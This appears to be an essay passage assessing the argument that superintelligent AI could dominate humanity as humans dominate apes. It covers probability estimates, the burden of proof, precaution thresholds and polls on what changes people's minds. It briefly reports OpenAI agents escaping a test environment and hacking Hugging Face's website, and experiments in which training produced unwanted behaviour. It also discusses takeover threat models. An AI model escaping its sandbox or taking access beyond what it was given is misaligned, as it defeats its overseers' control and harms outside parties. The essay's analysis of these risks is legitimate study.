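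The first two premises look much stronger now than they did in 2021. AI has proved a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and companies are competing to build agents. Treating both premises as certain would raise the 2021 total to about 10%, but a proper update would change the other numbers too. If such systems arrive decades before 2070, people have less time to learn how to make them safe, but they also have real systems to learn from.

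Carlsmith points out that multiplying the probabilities of premises can mislead people. They may hesitate to call anything more than 90% likely, and ten premises at 90% have a combined probability of only 35%. They may also fail to imagine how much the earlier premises would change their minds about the later ones. Someone who had just watched AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage might be far more pessimistic about what came next. To check for this, Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises and again got about 5%, but was already used to thinking in terms of six.

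A short argument can make its conclusion seem too probable by leaving out steps that might fail. "Humans rule apes, so machines will rule humans" sounds more probable than Carlsmith's argument partly because it omits the incentives to build the machines and the difficulty of making them safe.

### What near certainty would take

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. This claim is conditional, so someone could agree with it and still expect humanity to survive by not building one.

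Proponents add four claims to the ape comparison. The first is that developers train AI systems without understanding what they have made. The second is that training would give a superintelligence strange goals, and keeping humans alive would almost never be the best way to achieve them. The third is that the superintelligence would defeat humanity in a conflict. The fourth is that people couldn't learn by trial and error, because the first serious failure would kill everyone. If the conclusion depends on all four claims, being 95% certain of it requires being about 98.7% certain of each claim on average, given the ones before it.

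The comparison with apes is evidence only about who would win the conflict, and it is a single example. It is especially hard to be so confident that training would almost always produce goals that lead to extinction. The experiments on o3 and Mythos 5 showed only that training can produce behaviour nobody wanted.

In a 2021 review of Carlsmith's report, Soares objected to multiplying the probabilities of the steps to catastrophe. He argued that survival, rather than catastrophe, needs many things to go right, and he put the probability of catastrophe above 77%. This difference in approach can greatly change the estimate. If three things each have a 60% chance of happening, the probability of catastrophe is 22% if catastrophe needs all three and 78% if survival does.

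The right calculation depends on what would happen if people took no special care. The ape comparison makes catastrophe seem like the natural outcome, because the apes didn't have to make any mistake for humans to overpower them. But developers are already taking some care, and how much more they need to take depends on what the machines are like.

Some versions of the argument don't conclude that AI will cause a catastrophe. The summary in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* concludes only that AI will dominate humans. One counterargument it lists is that powerful countries arguably control weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonies eventually became independent.

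Colonies that regained their independence, as India did from Britain in 1947, are an encouraging example, but their people were as intelligent as the colonisers and could learn to use the same weapons, laws and newspapers. No group of gorillas has ever taken back a forest from humans. If humans were as far behind a superintelligence as gorillas are behind humans, they would probably have to rely on its goodwill to regain any power they had lost.

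### Precaution and enhanced humans

The weakest conclusion, that superintelligence calls for investigation and precautions, doesn't require showing that a catastrophe is likely. But a rule under which too many things require caution is useless. AI Impacts lists a similar objection to another argument, that AI will have very large effects and large effects tend to bring large risks. The objection is that even small acts can have enormous effects, so by the same reasoning perhaps nobody should leave the house.

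A rule based on the ape comparison would be much narrower: we should be very careful about creating agents far more intelligent than we are. Carlsmith accepts that it would also apply to new biological agents, human or not. It would therefore cover a project to produce people as far beyond today's humans as humans are beyond chimpanzees.

This result isn't absurd, because a small group of such people might well come to dominate everyone else, and humans have often treated other humans terribly when they had the power to. Nielsen (2025) writes in *ASI existential risk* that enhancing human intelligence would probably increase the danger by helping people discover catastrophic technologies. Companies that connected brains to computers might also be able to change how their customers thought.

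The rule would be absurd if it covered every increase in intelligence. Average performance on IQ tests rose by roughly 30 points in the United States during the twentieth century, and nobody thinks this made younger generations a danger to older ones. Parents also don't need to fear having a clever child, because children grow up slowly among other people, need the same food and air, and usually care about their families. To explain why a machine calls for more caution, defenders of the argument have to point to a much larger gap in intelligence or to possibly very different goals. The comparison with apes illustrates the larger gap, but defenders need separate support for the claim about goals.

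Whether the argument justifies a precaution also depends on the precaution. Extinction would be so much worse than spending money on research into the danger that even a small chance of the research helping could justify it. Delaying AI, however, could lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. Suppose a year's delay postponed the end of malaria by a year, and about 600,000 more people died as a result. Since extinction would kill more than eight billion people, the delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 13,000. If AI could have prevented all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, the delay would have to lower that chance by more than about 1 in 130.

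These thresholds are low, and they would be lower if one counted future generations. But someone who wants a delay has to show that it would reduce the risk by that much. A delay might increase the risk if careful companies stopped while careless ones continued. The ape comparison doesn't help settle this, because we can't learn from it how likely extinction is or what would make it less likely.

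### Who has to prove what

People who doubt the danger often say that anyone who predicts extinction has to prove it, and people who fear it reply that anyone who wants to build a superintelligence has to prove that it is safe. Both can be right. A claim about the risk needs evidence, whether it puts the chance of extinction at 95% or calls it negligible. But a company that exposes everyone to a possible danger should have to investigate it first, even if its critics have proved nothing. Drug companies have to test a new drug before they sell it, even if nobody has shown that it is harmful.

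The ape comparison is good enough to justify asking AI companies for such evidence. Deciding what evidence should satisfy people is harder. A drug company can try a small dose on volunteers, but nobody can safely give a superintelligence the chance to take over to see whether it would. Demanding complete proof of safety would therefore amount to a permanent ban. A more practical rule, which Altman and Brockman proposed, would require stronger evidence as systems became more capable.

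Those who predict extinction have more to prove than those who predict a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places and very different circumstances, so even an unprecedented disaster might leave survivors who could adapt. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why every attempt to intervene, survive and adapt would fail. Permanent disempowerment wouldn't require a disaster, but anyone who predicts it has to explain why people could never take back the decisions they had handed over to machines.

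Nielsen thinks people disagree partly because they differ in how much they trust simple models and rough arguments. He compares the dispute to early climate research. At the start of the twentieth century, the Swedish scientists Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström disagreed about whether carbon dioxide from burning coal could warm the Earth, because they relied on different simple models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s, and the modern consensus formed in the 1980s and 1990s. Arrhenius turned out to be right about the warming, but an observer in 1900 would have had trouble telling which scientist to believe.

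Nielsen acknowledges that, although physicists can calculate how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, nobody can calculate what an agent more intelligent than themselves will do. Better models may therefore reduce uncertainty about superintelligence less than they did about the climate.

### Danger without superintelligence

Nielsen argues that people concentrate too much on whether machines will escape human control. He worries mainly about the power that superintelligence would give anyone who used it. There may be a cheap and easy way to kill most of humanity, which Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", that nobody has found yet. A superintelligence could find it much sooner than human scientists would. Even if most systems refused to help people use it, someone could build a system that would help, or modify an existing one so that it would.

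Nielsen's example of people who might want such help is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training. Its leaders tried to bring about the end of the world. According to a historian Nielsen quotes, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens. This supports Nielsen's claim that some people want a catastrophe, but it also shows that a group with money, scientists and a deadly chemical can fail to cause one. It isn't clear how much of what the cult lacked could have come from an AI.

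In his argument, Nielsen assumes that superintelligence already exists, but human scientists could find a recipe for ruin without it, only more slowly. Someone who used the recipe wouldn't have to be more intelligent than the victims, so this danger has little to do with why humans dominate apes.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that less capable AI can also be dangerous if people use it widely or let it make important decisions. For example, if hospitals, banks and power companies all relied on the same model, one flaw could affect them all at once. But Sienicki and Sienicki don't think this shows that such systems could cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who claims they could has to explain how the harm would spread and why people could never recover.

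Refuting the ape comparison would therefore not show that AI is safe. Nor does having many arguments for catastrophe show that its probability is high. If ten independent arguments each had a 5% chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be about 40%. But AI Impacts notes that the ten arguments on its list often describe the same events in different terms, so adding them together would count some dangers several times.

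### What changes people's minds

In September 2026, a warning about human extinction from Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, spread much further than earlier warnings. Fortune (2026) suggested several reasons. OpenAI's agents had recently escaped a test environment and hacked the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Coxon wrote with authority, and Anthropic's head of alignment quickly agreed that AI could kill everyone. People were also worried about jobs and data centres. The hacking is evidence that AI agents can get access nobody meant to give them, but worries about jobs have no bearing on whether a superintelligence would take over.

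A 2024 poll shows even more clearly that an argument can seem convincing without being relevant. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, members of the American public estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, before and after reading one of eleven arguments. Ten of these were real, and the other was presented as showing that AI might threaten humanity but was only an argument that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People rated the music argument the third most compelling of the eleven.

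In the main round, 20% of the 500 people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and the rest kept them the same. If people had moved up or down at random, a gap this large between the first two groups would still appear roughly one time in 15. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. The second species argument raised estimates less than arguments about human processes getting out of control, such as people using AI to develop catastrophic weapons. But only about 45 people read each argument, so the ranking is very rough.

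In an earlier round, when the pollsters printed counterarguments below each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and only seven raised them. Printing objections did not make the arguments any less sound. The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. The average starting estimate was 24%, and one commenter suggested that people who started with a higher number than the 5% this argument gave as an example moved down towards it.

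A public event with Soares at Harvard University in March 2026 had a larger effect. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then had a longer conversation with Kestin, who raised objections, and then the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that among the 89 people who estimated the risk both before and after the event, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70% and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. They were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

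Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The experts may have already known the arguments, or they may have noticed weaknesses that newcomers missed. The results fit either explanation, and there was no comparison group that heard a different talk. The audience had also chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and one of the two people who reported the results co-wrote the book.

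For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people who work in AI and gave each person one of four short passages to read, including one by Russell about the dangers of AI and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. None of the passages changed their views significantly. The experts tended to see future AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they may not be able to control.

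Their answers show why it is useful to distinguish being concerned about a risk from thinking it likely. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, since one can take a danger seriously and still think that others exaggerate it.

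In Field's survey, 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence fairly well or very well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Those who knew it better were somewhat less likely to think that people overstate the risks. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But the correlation was weak (−0.23), and people already worried may be more likely to read about the subject. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers who did came from a single fellowship programme.

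Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of such disagreements in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. They used several language models to break guests' statements about AI into separate premises, then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, about 40% of the basic disagreements concerned cause and effect, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts, and 11% values. Koçak and colleagues didn't judge who was right, and podcast guests may not be typical of other people.

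LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Evidence about the pace of progress accumulates every year, but it is much harder to learn whether people could recover, because recovering from many smaller failures does not show whether they would survive a much larger one.
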